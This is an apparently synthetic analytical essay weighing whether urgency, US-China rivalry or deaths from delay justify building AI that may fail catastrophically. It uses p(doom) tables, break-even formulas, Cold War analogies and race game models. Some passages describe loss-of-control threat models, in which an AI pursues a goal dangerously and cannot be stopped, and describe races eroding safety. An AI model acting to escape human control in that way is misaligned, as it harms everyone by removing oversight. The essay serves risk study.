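# Urgency as a reason to build AI that may well fail: how to judge the argument

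## The argument from urgency and what it must show

The argument from urgency is the claim that a deadline or a rival justifies taking a step that its supporters admit has a high chance of failure. Doctors and generals have long argued this way. In artificial intelligence, the step is building systems more capable than any before them, and failure means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

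Many of those who admit the risk work on AI. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he and his colleagues earnestly believe AI could kill all humans, as Curi, Mills and Fried reported in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Two months later the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping or pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable. He gave as reasons that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build AI safely. He said Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that they could not.

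Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Hubinger admitted that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. A frontier developer is a company or state project building the most capable AI systems of its time. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin counted four companies at the top in September 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

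People could lose control of AI gradually. In the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), David Krueger, who runs the nonprofit Evitable, describes people handing over one decision after another to AI, including decisions about whom to kill in a war. The fear is that a system with that much power could do something dangerous while pursuing a goal somebody gave it, and that nobody could stop it.

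### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. There is a deadline.
2. Missing it would be very bad.
3. Acting now may fail, and fail badly.
4. No safer option meets the deadline.
5. So the right course is to act now.

Without premise 3, this would be an ordinary case for investing in a promising technology. Premise 4 is easy to overlook, but someone who rejects it can accept the deadline, dread missing it and still reject the conclusion, because they think a slower version of the same project would arrive in time. Amodei argued this way when he called for a slower pace in September 2026. He held in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers spent the time on alignment.

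The four premises, even if true, do not establish the conclusion. Missing the deadline would be very bad, but so would a failed attempt, so the argument must also show which is worse and how likely each is.

### Three kinds of deadline

In one form of the argument, the deadline is the date a rival would finish. According to Curi and colleagues, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026 that the United States cannot pause because China will not, and that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters".

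Another form of the argument applies to a developer that is already ahead. It can use its time lead over its nearest rival for testing and alignment without losing first place. On this argument, a careful developer whose lead is about to run out should take the dangerous step while it still has some months left. Leading may also bring influence. Amodei thinks that a company's safety practices spread to its competitors more readily when it leads, though he grants that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He rejects the cruder version, in which the safe company rushes to finish before the unsafe ones do.

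The last form of the argument does not depend on a competitor. People are dying now of diseases that AI might help to cure, and each year of waiting adds to the deaths. Amodei expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of an illness for which a cure came a few years later. The harm from waiting accumulates, so there is no single deadline for everyone, although someone who is already ill may need a cure by a particular date.

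Each form of the argument has a different default outcome, which is what one expects to happen if the decision-maker does not take the risky step. If a rival is close behind, the default is that somebody else builds the system. If a lead is about to expire, the default is that somebody builds it later and in more of a hurry. If the concern is deaths during the delay, the default is a world much like the present one, including ordinary mortality, with advanced AI arriving later or not at all. These outcomes are very different, so an advocate who starts with competition from China and ends with deaths from cancer has changed the default partway through the argument.

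### The break-even probability

Failures differ as well. Suppose a doctor gives a dying patient a last experimental drug with no side effects. If it fails, the patient dies as he would have done anyway, and the attempt has cost him nothing. AI projects can fail like that: a company spends a fortune training a mediocre model and the world goes on as before. The failure that Hubinger has in mind adds harm, and it falls on people who would otherwise have gone on living. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, narrows the gap by pointing out that everyone alive is going to die anyway.)

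A short formula brings these pieces together. Let S, F and D be the values of success, failure and the default outcome, and let p be the chance of success. Going ahead has an expected value of pS + (1 − p)F. Holding back has the value D. Going ahead has the better expected result when p is greater than

p* = (D − F) / (S − F)

and p* is the break-even probability.

Suppose success is worth 100 and failure 0. If the default is worth 2, then p* is 2%, and a developer that puts its chance of success slightly above that should go ahead, even though it expects about a 98% chance of failure. If the default is worth 60, p* rises to 60%, and a developer that puts its chance of success at 50% should hold back. The two cases differ only in how good the world would be without the gamble.

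The required chance of success, p*, also depends on how bad failure would be. If the default stays at 60 and failure is only a little worse, so that F is 50, p* drops to 10/50, or 20%. If failure is no worse than the default, F equals D, p* is zero, and any chance of success is enough. The dying patient is in this position, which explains why the medical comparison is so persuasive. An advocate who uses the comparison for AI must first show that a failed attempt would also leave things no worse than the default.

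Someone who argues from urgency concedes that p, the chance of success, may be low. If it is 10%, then for building to be worthwhile, the default must be worth less than 10 on a scale where catastrophe is 0 and success is 100. So the argument depends on the default being nearly as bad as failure. Bessent makes this kind of claim when he puts a Chinese lead in AI at the very bottom of the scale. A critic will answer that a world led by an authoritarian state could be terrible but would still have billions of people alive in it, some of whom might one day change it, while extinction would leave no one to try.

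Supporters can reply that the default may itself contain the catastrophe, which is a better argument than insisting on how terrible the rival's rule would be. Suppose that if the first developer holds back, the rival will build the same kind of system, with the same stakes and a chance q of success. The default is then worth 100 × q, and the break-even probability is q. A developer with a 30% chance of success exceeds the break-even probability if its rival has a 25% chance, but the world still faces a 70% chance of catastrophe. This is why people can find the reasoning sound and the result appalling.

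The default can also be better than it looks, because a developer who holds back today can still build later. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two years of work on alignment would raise the chance of success from 75% to 90%, and that waiting would lose 2 points of value. The default is then worth 88, and a developer with a 75% chance today falls well short of that. Amodei's claim about an extra year or two has the same structure.

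### The odds that developers and researchers have stated

The industry calls the admitted chance of failure p(doom), which Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Most of the well-known numbers began as remarks. Amodei gave his on a conference stage (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025), Sundar Pichai of Google gave his on a podcast (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2025), and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped to found the field, gave his in a BBC interview (NDTV, *Will AI End Humanity?*). Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind was answering a question from Fortune (2026). Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, was announcing his return to the company (Semafor, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). Neel Nanda and Geoffrey Irving spoke in video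 interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research (summarised in smartmania.cz, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*).

| Who | When | Event | Time span | Stated chance | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 17 September 2025 | The future of AI goes "really, really badly" | None given | 25% | Axios |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI | On record by June 2025 | AI destroys the world | None given | Up to 20% | Axios |
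| Sundar Pichai, head of Google | On record by June 2025 | AI destroys humanity | None given | No number; "actually pretty high" | Axios |
| Lila Ibrahim, chief AI readiness officer, Google DeepMind | August 2026 | Human extinction | None given | "Not zero" | Fortune |
| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science, Anthropic | 8 September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within the next decade | Over 10% | Curi and colleagues |
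| Paul Christiano, joining OpenAI's board | September 2026 | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | "Very near term" | No number; "meaningful risk" | Semafor |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Potentially within a decade | 10% | NDTV |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | Autumn 2026 | Human extinction | None reported | At least 10% | smartmania.cz |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Autumn 2026 | Human extinction | None reported | About half | smartmania.cz |
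| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | On record by September 2026 | "Doom", undefined | None given | No number; far less likely than nuclear holocaust | Axios |

These percentages refer to different events and mean little unless the event is specified. Amodei's earlier range of 10 to 25% was for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A disaster could fit that description and leave most people alive. Hinton used to give 10 to 20% for the end of humanity within 30 years, according to The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*; his newer figure covers a much shorter span. Hubinger's 10% is also very different from the 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years, unless safeguards improve, that more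 than 270 experts gave the MIT AI Risk Initiative. They meant over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, NDTV reported.

Surveys specify the event they ask about, but not always a date. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the exact wording and reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 answers. A survey from December 2024, which the research group AI Impacts did not publish until September 2026, had a median of 10% and a mean of 18% from 1,489 answers. Roughly a tenth of the people contacted had replied, according to smartmania.cz. The spread is more informative than the median. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes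 that a quarter of these researchers said 1% or less and another quarter said 25% or more.

The answer depends heavily on who is asked. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, an audience that had chosen to attend gave a mean of 50.5% to nearly the same question. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers put the question to 241 language models from 33 developers, and the title gives the result. The models learned from what people had already written, so their answers should not be counted as 241 independent estimates.

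Specialist forecasters disagree just as widely. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) compares two groups' estimates. In 2023, nine forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%. A larger group of superforecasters (people with a better than average record of prediction) and other experts put the chance of AI-caused extinction by the end of this century at 0.38%. The events and dates differ again, but hardly enough to explain an eightyfold difference.

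### Why these figures are judgements

Airlines can estimate the risk of a crash from records of past flights, but no such record exists for superintelligence. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay reposted in 2026, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that no validated model or method supports these probabilities, and that expressing a vague fear as a percentage makes it look like a finding. They do not object to forecasting in general. Ordinary forecasters improve because someone scores their forecasts. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's method, which is to tie the forecast to something observable, set a deadline and wait. Waiting to see whether a forecast was right does not work for human extinction.

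The people quoted above mostly agree. Hinton has called such estimates a "wild guess" and a gut feeling, LeCun says much the same despite holding the opposite view of the risk, and Ibrahim told Fortune that anything beyond "not zero" would be guessing. Interests may also influence the guesses. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told The Irish Times that what people want influences what they predict, and that for some the warnings may be partly marketing. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, another of Palisade's interviewees, urged viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

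A deeper difficulty is that the answer depends on what people do next. Amodei rejects the idea that AI development is a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers and governments can change the odds. Pichai is optimistic for a similar reason, since he expects humanity to rally as the danger grows. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists assumptions that affect the estimates, including how hard alignment turns out to be and how institutions respond, but still treats expert guesses as worth using when setting priorities. That seems right for premise 3. When people who build these systems put the chance of killing everyone at one in ten, the burden of proof shifts to anyone who wants to treat the danger as negligible. But guesses this imprecise cannot show that one developer's 30% is better than another's 25%.

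They also don't fit the formula directly, because most of them are forecasts for the whole world, covering every developer, whereas the formula needs the chance of success if a particular developer takes a particular step. Christiano came closer in a post quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), where he wrote that he expects a permanent loss of control if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment. A 10% chance of extinction also doesn't imply a 90% chance of success, because the other 90% includes AI that disappoints and disasters that fall short of extinction. Amodei did pair his 25% with a 75% chance that things go "really, really well". Even if that were a developer's own chance of success, it would justify going ahead only if the default were worth less than 75, and the statements in the table include no estimate of the default's value.

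Anyone judging a particular case has to answer seven questions in order. The first three are whether the deadline is real, whether competition makes racing the best choice, and whether someone less careful would build the system anyway. The next two are how the harm from delay compares with the chance of catastrophe, and who has the right to expose everyone to that risk. The last two are whether pressure has distorted the judgement, and on what conditions a developer may go ahead.

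## Checking whether the deadline is real

Anyone who says there is no time to wait has a date in mind, even if only a rough one. A reader judging the argument should find out where that date came from, what evidence supports it, what the world would lose once it passes, and whether acting now would bring it closer.

A rival's finish date is a forecast, usually made by people without inside knowledge of the project. The claim that a lead will expire depends on two forecasts, one for the leader and one for the follower. A political window, such as the last year of a sympathetic government, has a firm end date, though a later government may reopen it. A company's own deadline, such as a funding round or a product launch, is the easiest to verify. It is also the weakest reason for exposing other people to a risk, because the company chose the date and can usually move it.

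The consequences of missing a deadline matter as much as its date. A spacecraft that narrowly misses its launch window for Mars has to wait about 26 months for another. A company that loses a few customers each month loses only a few more if it takes another month. A sudden, large loss can justify accepting much more danger to save a few weeks. When losses build up gradually, the developer has to compare one more month's loss with the safety that a month's work would add.

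### The race between the United States and China

American officials of both parties say the country is in an AI race with China, but none of the three quoted here gave a specific deadline. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Vice President Vance's warning that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI, and Senator Chuck Schumer's that a country behind on AI will fall behind everywhere. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued from urgency most directly when he said of military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

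Anthropic's *2028* (2026) does give a deadline, and makes the best case that there is a contest the democracies must win. The company expects AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a data center" by 2028. It argues that such systems could let an authoritarian government watch and repress its citizens without human enforcers, and that an army could field a new AI capability within weeks. A lead could also grow by itself, because AI models increasingly help to build their successors. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they act now. It adds that a close race would push companies on both sides to skip safety work, and that Chinese developers already publish less of it. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had released any safety test results.

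The evidence on chips in Anthropic's paper is strong, but it suggests that China is a long way from overtaking the United States. The paper cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese executives also name the shortage of chips as a chief constraint. This could change if the American government loosens export controls or leaves the loopholes open, so the paper's deadline really depends on American policy. That is a good reason to enforce the controls, as the paper recommends, but a much weaker reason to build a dangerous system sooner.

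Law professors Arbel and Tokson reply that the race has no finish line. The space race ended with a Moon landing, but rivals copy weapons and software, so the first country to develop them keeps its advantage only by using it to disable the other permanently. Anthropic concedes part of this, writing that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line and that the contest will be ongoing. If so, there is no particular day on which everything is lost.

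The deadline might be real if AI systems became able to improve themselves, since a few months' lead could then become insurmountable. Arbel and Tokson doubt this because they expect shortages of hardware and electricity to slow the leader down, and the follower to catch up once its own systems reach the same stage. Nobody has seen this process play out, so their confidence is hard to justify, and an advocate of racing can reasonably take the possibility seriously. But developers would find a rapidly self-improving system the hardest kind to control, so if the deadline is real for this reason, the attempt is also more likely to fail.

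The evidence about Chinese aims is thinner. Anthropic points to tens of billions of dollars of state investment, an army that buys commercial AI, and a government initiative to spread AI through the economy. These show that Beijing wants to lead and to use AI widely, but not that it plans to build superintelligence by any particular year. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, warns against mistaking such ambitions for achievements. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for instance, but lacks the advanced chips to turn the extra power into useful computing. On a visit to Washington, Qian asked people how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Without one, any lead can be judged too small, and the argument for urgency can continue indefinitely.

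Racing may also help the rival. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and so showed competitors that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Chinese developers also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Arbel and Tokson report Anthropic's finding that three Chinese developers had run more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that make advanced chips have lasted for decades, but those leads depend on factories and manufacturing know-how, while a good idea about training can spread in a research paper.

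A large American lead could make a different danger more likely. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, compares the present to 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. He suggests that China, fearing an attack on its weaker systems, might try to seize Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. This is a guess about what Chinese leaders are thinking, but anyone who argues for the largest possible lead should account for this risk.

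### How far behind China is

Most measurements of the gap between China and the United States compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones, which only their developers control. The lag between them is a proxy for the gap between the countries because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. It used a method from school examinations, in which the chance that an AI model solves a task is σ(θ − δ). Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability matches difficulty. From the test results, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's ability was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released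 eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own choice of tests had suggested a lag of about two months. The Chinese model almost matched the best American one on mathematics, but scored 44% against 78% on a private test of translating software between programming languages.

CAISI also sees the gap widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that an index by the independent firm Artificial Analysis shows the gap holding steady, and that CAISI, as a US government body, may have its own agenda. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a shorter average lag of four months for open-weight models since January 2026. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones.

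Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, prompted both alarm and reassurance in July 2026. It topped a popular coding leaderboard, and *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported analysts' view that it could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks". The White House adviser David Sacks argued that the United States should not slow AI down with excessive regulation (NDTV, *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*). British and American government testers then tried Kimi K3 on 41 real browser vulnerabilities (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). It scored 32.2%, against 76.2% for the leading American models, and never gained full control of the target, which the American models did in 20 cases. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months on cyber skills in October.

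| Published | Measured by | Models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and the best available | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | UK AI Security Institute, reported by NDTV | Leading Chinese open-weight and closed | 4 to 7 months |
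| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed, cyber skills only | 6 to 7 months |

The proxy can overstate or understate the true gap. Anthropic says Chinese companies increasingly keep their best models private, which would make the true gap smaller. American companies also hold models back, which would make it larger. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners.

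Amodei argues that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. But a lag of four months means that Chinese models now match American models from four months ago. If American companies stopped today, their Chinese rivals would need roughly four months to catch up, and perhaps longer, because they would have no newer American models to copy.

### When advanced AI might arrive

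Forecasts for the technology itself vary far more than estimates of the lag, partly because people are forecasting different things. In January 2025 Amodei expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" in 2026 or 2027. By May 2026 his company's date for transformative AI was 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) set a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. Such a system could transform AI research without matching people at everything else. The date is also a goal, which OpenAI could miss.

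The Forecasting Research Institute used a more demanding standard, asking a panel of experts when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, in both cases assuming that such AI arrives before 2100. The institute has also warned that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

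In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding complains that advanced AI has been two years away ever since he began following the field in 2017. This doesn't refute Anthropic's date, because a forecast that has slipped by a year may still be roughly right. Ding's more serious objection is that earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, took decades to change armies and economies. If AI takes ten years to affect national power, export controls look less attractive, because China would have time to develop its own chips.

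A calculation shows how much depends on the date. Suppose a developer has a 60% chance of success if it builds now and 85% after two more years of safety work, and that a rival finishing first would leave the world at 30, where catastrophe is 0 and success is 100. (These numbers are invented.) If r is the chance that the rival finishes within the two years, waiting is worth

85(1 − r) + 30r = 85 − 55r

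and building now is worth 60. Waiting is better if r is below 25/55, or about 45%. Somebody who expects advanced AI in 2028 might put r at 80%, which makes waiting worth 41, and would build now. Somebody who trusts the panel's median might put r at 5%, which makes waiting worth about 82. They agree about the danger and about the rival, and the date alone leads them to opposite decisions. With expert opinion spread over more than twenty years, 2028 is too uncertain to settle the matter, though nobody can rely on having until 2050 either. And a rival that is behind will probably finish later than whatever date the forecasters give for the first such system.

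### The German bomb

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, began with a deadline of this kind. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that fission might lead to a new kind of bomb. Germany had excellent physicists and access to uranium. If only Hitler had had such a weapon, the loss would have been sudden and enormous.

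In 1942 the German army concluded that an atomic bomb would come too late to affect the war, but the Allies did not know this. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission called Alsos reached Strasbourg, where its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, read the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. He concluded that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near having one. The German physicists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction in a reactor.

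Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, had joined the Manhattan Project because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter a German one. When he learned that the Germans had given up on theirs, he asked to leave, and left Los Alamos on Christmas Eve 1944. In a 1985 essay he tried to explain why his colleagues stayed. Some wanted to find out whether the bomb would work, some thought it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some worried about their careers. Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945. The first test came ten weeks later, on 16 July, and the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

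The Manhattan Project began as a precaution against a German bomb. By the time that danger had gone, the project had factories and many thousands of staff, and the war was not yet won. There may have been good reasons to continue, but they were different from the original one. The argument that a bomb would shorten the war with Japan was about the harm of delay, and it needed its own comparison with the alternatives.

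### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental missile, and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch the satellite Sputnik. In August 1958 US intelligence estimated that the first missiles would be operational in 1959, and that the Soviet Union could have 100 about a year after that and 500 within two or three years. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged American fears by boasting about his missile production. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960.

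That August an American satellite returned the first usable photographs of Soviet territory. By September 1961 American intelligence had lowered its estimate of the Soviet force to 10 to 25 launchers. Historians now generally count four operational launchers at the main base, Plesetsk. The forecast had been an estimate of how many missiles Soviet factories could produce, but many people took it as a prediction of how many they would produce. The US Air Force, which would operate most of the American missiles, had consistently given higher figures than the Army and Navy.

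Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that he saw no missile gap. The administration expanded the American force anyway, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Many historians think Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for the American advantage. If they are right, the response to a gap that did not exist helped cause the Cuban missile crisis.

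### What the two cases can prove

People remember these cases because the alarm was false, so we can't use them to estimate how often such alarms are false. Other rivals have arrived earlier than expected. In 1949 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Both cases also differ from AI because the leading AI companies publish papers and sell their products, which gives each side far more information about the other than Goudsmit had before Strasbourg.

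Defenders of both programmes can also reply that we should judge a decision by the evidence available at the time, and that caution was reasonable on that evidence. In 1941 nobody outside Germany could rule out a German bomb. This is a good defence of starting the Manhattan Project, but a weaker defence of continuing it after November 1944 without asking again whether it was necessary, or of expanding a missile force after the satellites had found so few missiles to match.

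The reply is even weaker for superintelligence. If the bomb had not worked, the United States would have lost about two billion dollars and a great deal of scientific labour. A developer that builds superintelligence in case a rival gets there first risks one disaster to guard against another possible one. If uncertainty about the rival's progress is a reason to assume the worst, uncertainty about whether the developer's own system will be aligned is just as good a reason.

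## Checking whether competition makes racing the best choice

A country can be wrong to race even if it has a real rival a few months behind it. Whether racing is the best choice depends on what the rival will do, and the rival is making the same calculation. Supporters of racing often reply that the country should race whatever the rival does, to avoid losing if the rival races and to win if it stops. *The Selfish Moratorium*, by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, quotes James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute arguing along these lines that a moratorium on superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

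In this debate, "racing" means developing AI faster by giving up some safety, and "stopping" means not developing superintelligence while continuing to use AI for ordinary purposes.

### Dominance, the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

A strategy is dominant if it gives a player the better result whatever the other player does. A player with a dominant strategy doesn't need to guess what the other player is planning.

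In a prisoner's dilemma, both players have a dominant strategy, but when both follow it, each ends up worse off than if neither had. A philosophy teacher's essay, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), gives nuclear weapons as an example. Suppose a country loses 1 by building them and can take 2 from its rival if it alone has them. A lone builder gains 1 and its rival loses 2. If both build, neither can take anything and both lose 1. Building leaves a country better off by 1 whatever its rival does, so both build and end at −1 instead of 0. A promise not to build is worthless here, because each country gains by breaking it.

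In an assurance game (also called a stag hunt or a trust dilemma), each side prefers to stop if the other stops and to race if the other races. Both stopping and both racing are stable outcomes, meaning that neither side gains by changing course alone. Both sides prefer that both stop, but a country that doubts its rival will stop may race out of fear. A treaty therefore mainly needs evidence that both sides are keeping to it, whereas a treaty in a prisoner's dilemma needs penalties.

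### A worked game

Two countries, A and B, each choose whether to race or stop. All the numbers are illustrative. Winning alone is worth 10 and losing is worth 0. If both stop, they share the benefits of slower development and get 5 each. A catastrophe is worth −100 to both. If only one country races, the chance of catastrophe is p. If both race it is p + d, where d is the danger that competition adds, and if no catastrophe happens each country wins half the time. The expected payoffs are:

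- both stop: 5 each
- racing alone: 10(1 − p) − 100p
- stopping while the other races: −100p
- both race: 5(1 − p − d) − 100(p + d) each

In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

Illustrative payoffs with p = 2% and d = 2%:

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 5, 5 | −2, 7.8 |
| **A races** | 7.8, −2 | 0.8, 0.8 |

A does better by racing whether B stops (7.8 against 5) or races (0.8 against −2). Racing is therefore dominant for both countries, and each ends up with 0.8 when it could have had 5 if both had stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the supporters of racing have described the situation correctly.

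Illustrative payoffs with p = 10% and d = 2%:

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 5, 5 | −10, −1 |
| **A races** | −1, −10 | −7.6, −7.6 |

This is now an assurance game, in which each country does best by doing what the other does. A country that races against a rival that has stopped gets −1, because a 10% chance of catastrophe outweighs the prize, so it should stop if the other stops. If the other is racing, most of the danger exists already, and joining in gives a better payoff (−7.6) than standing aside (−10).

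Illustrative payoffs with p = 10% and d = 6%:

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 5, 5 | −10, −1 |
| **A races** | −1, −10 | −11.8, −11.8 |

Competition now adds so much danger that a country should stop even if its rival does not. Stopping is dominant.

Two comparisons determine which game the countries are playing. Racing against a rival that has stopped is worthwhile only if 10 − 110p is more than 5, so p must be below about 4.5%. Racing against a rival that is also racing is worthwhile only if d is below (1 − p)/21, a threshold between 4% and 5% for the values of p used here.

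So anyone who calls the AI race a prisoner's dilemma is claiming that a lone racer would be fairly safe, or that the harm of catastrophe is not much greater than the benefit of victory. If p is 25%, Amodei's figure for the world as a whole, racing alone beats a shared stop only if catastrophe is valued at no worse than −10.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes a similar calculation but values a pause less, at 0 for both sides. If catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game when p reaches 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Hunter Ash, a defender of racing whom the essay criticises, put the threshold "well north of 50%", which makes sense only if catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. The essay sets d at zero because it assumes that only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. It adds that if a loser's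 misaligned system could also cause one, stopping would be dominant at high levels of risk.

### How much danger competition adds

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of how a race adds danger. Several teams compete to build the first AI, which is assumed to be very powerful. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

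Suppose that none of the n teams knows its own capability or any other team's. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), so safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises. If μ/(en) is more than 1, teams choose full safety.

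More information usually increases the danger too. For maximum enmity and μ = 2, which makes skill count for a good deal more than cutting corners, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak cuts corners on safety to make up for it. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team wins but has to keep the runner-up from overtaking it. If the leader is ahead by Δ, the runner-up can pass it only by cutting its safety at least Δ below the leader's. The leader therefore lowers its own safety to Δ/e, where e is the enmity between teams, because at that level passing it is no longer worth the risk. Its precautions range from full when the lead is wide to almost none when it is narrow.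 Adding teams or publishing their capabilities does not always increase the danger. If skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, extra teams reduce the danger because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win. If enmity is low and skill matters little, publishing everyone's capability can be safer than letting each team know only its own.

This is awkward for a regulator, who needs estimates of the gap between rivals to check whether a deadline is real. The leader may learn from the same estimates that it would risk losing by being careful. Still, whether racing is the best choice in this model depends largely on enmity (e), and the alarming percentages assume teams that hate losing as much as disaster. The payoffs in the worked game (10, 0 and −100) correspond to an enmity of only 10/110, or about 0.09. Two uninformed teams with so little enmity would take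 full precautions unless skill hardly mattered.

Supporters of racing argue that d is small because alignment researchers need advanced systems to study and can use them to help with the research, so slowing AI down would slow alignment down as well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, answer that racing shortens the time available at every stage. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. A race also makes safety tests less useful, because discovering that a system is dangerous does little good if competition keeps the developer from stopping. Some of the necessary work is political, and faster engineering does not speed up legislation or treaty negotiations.

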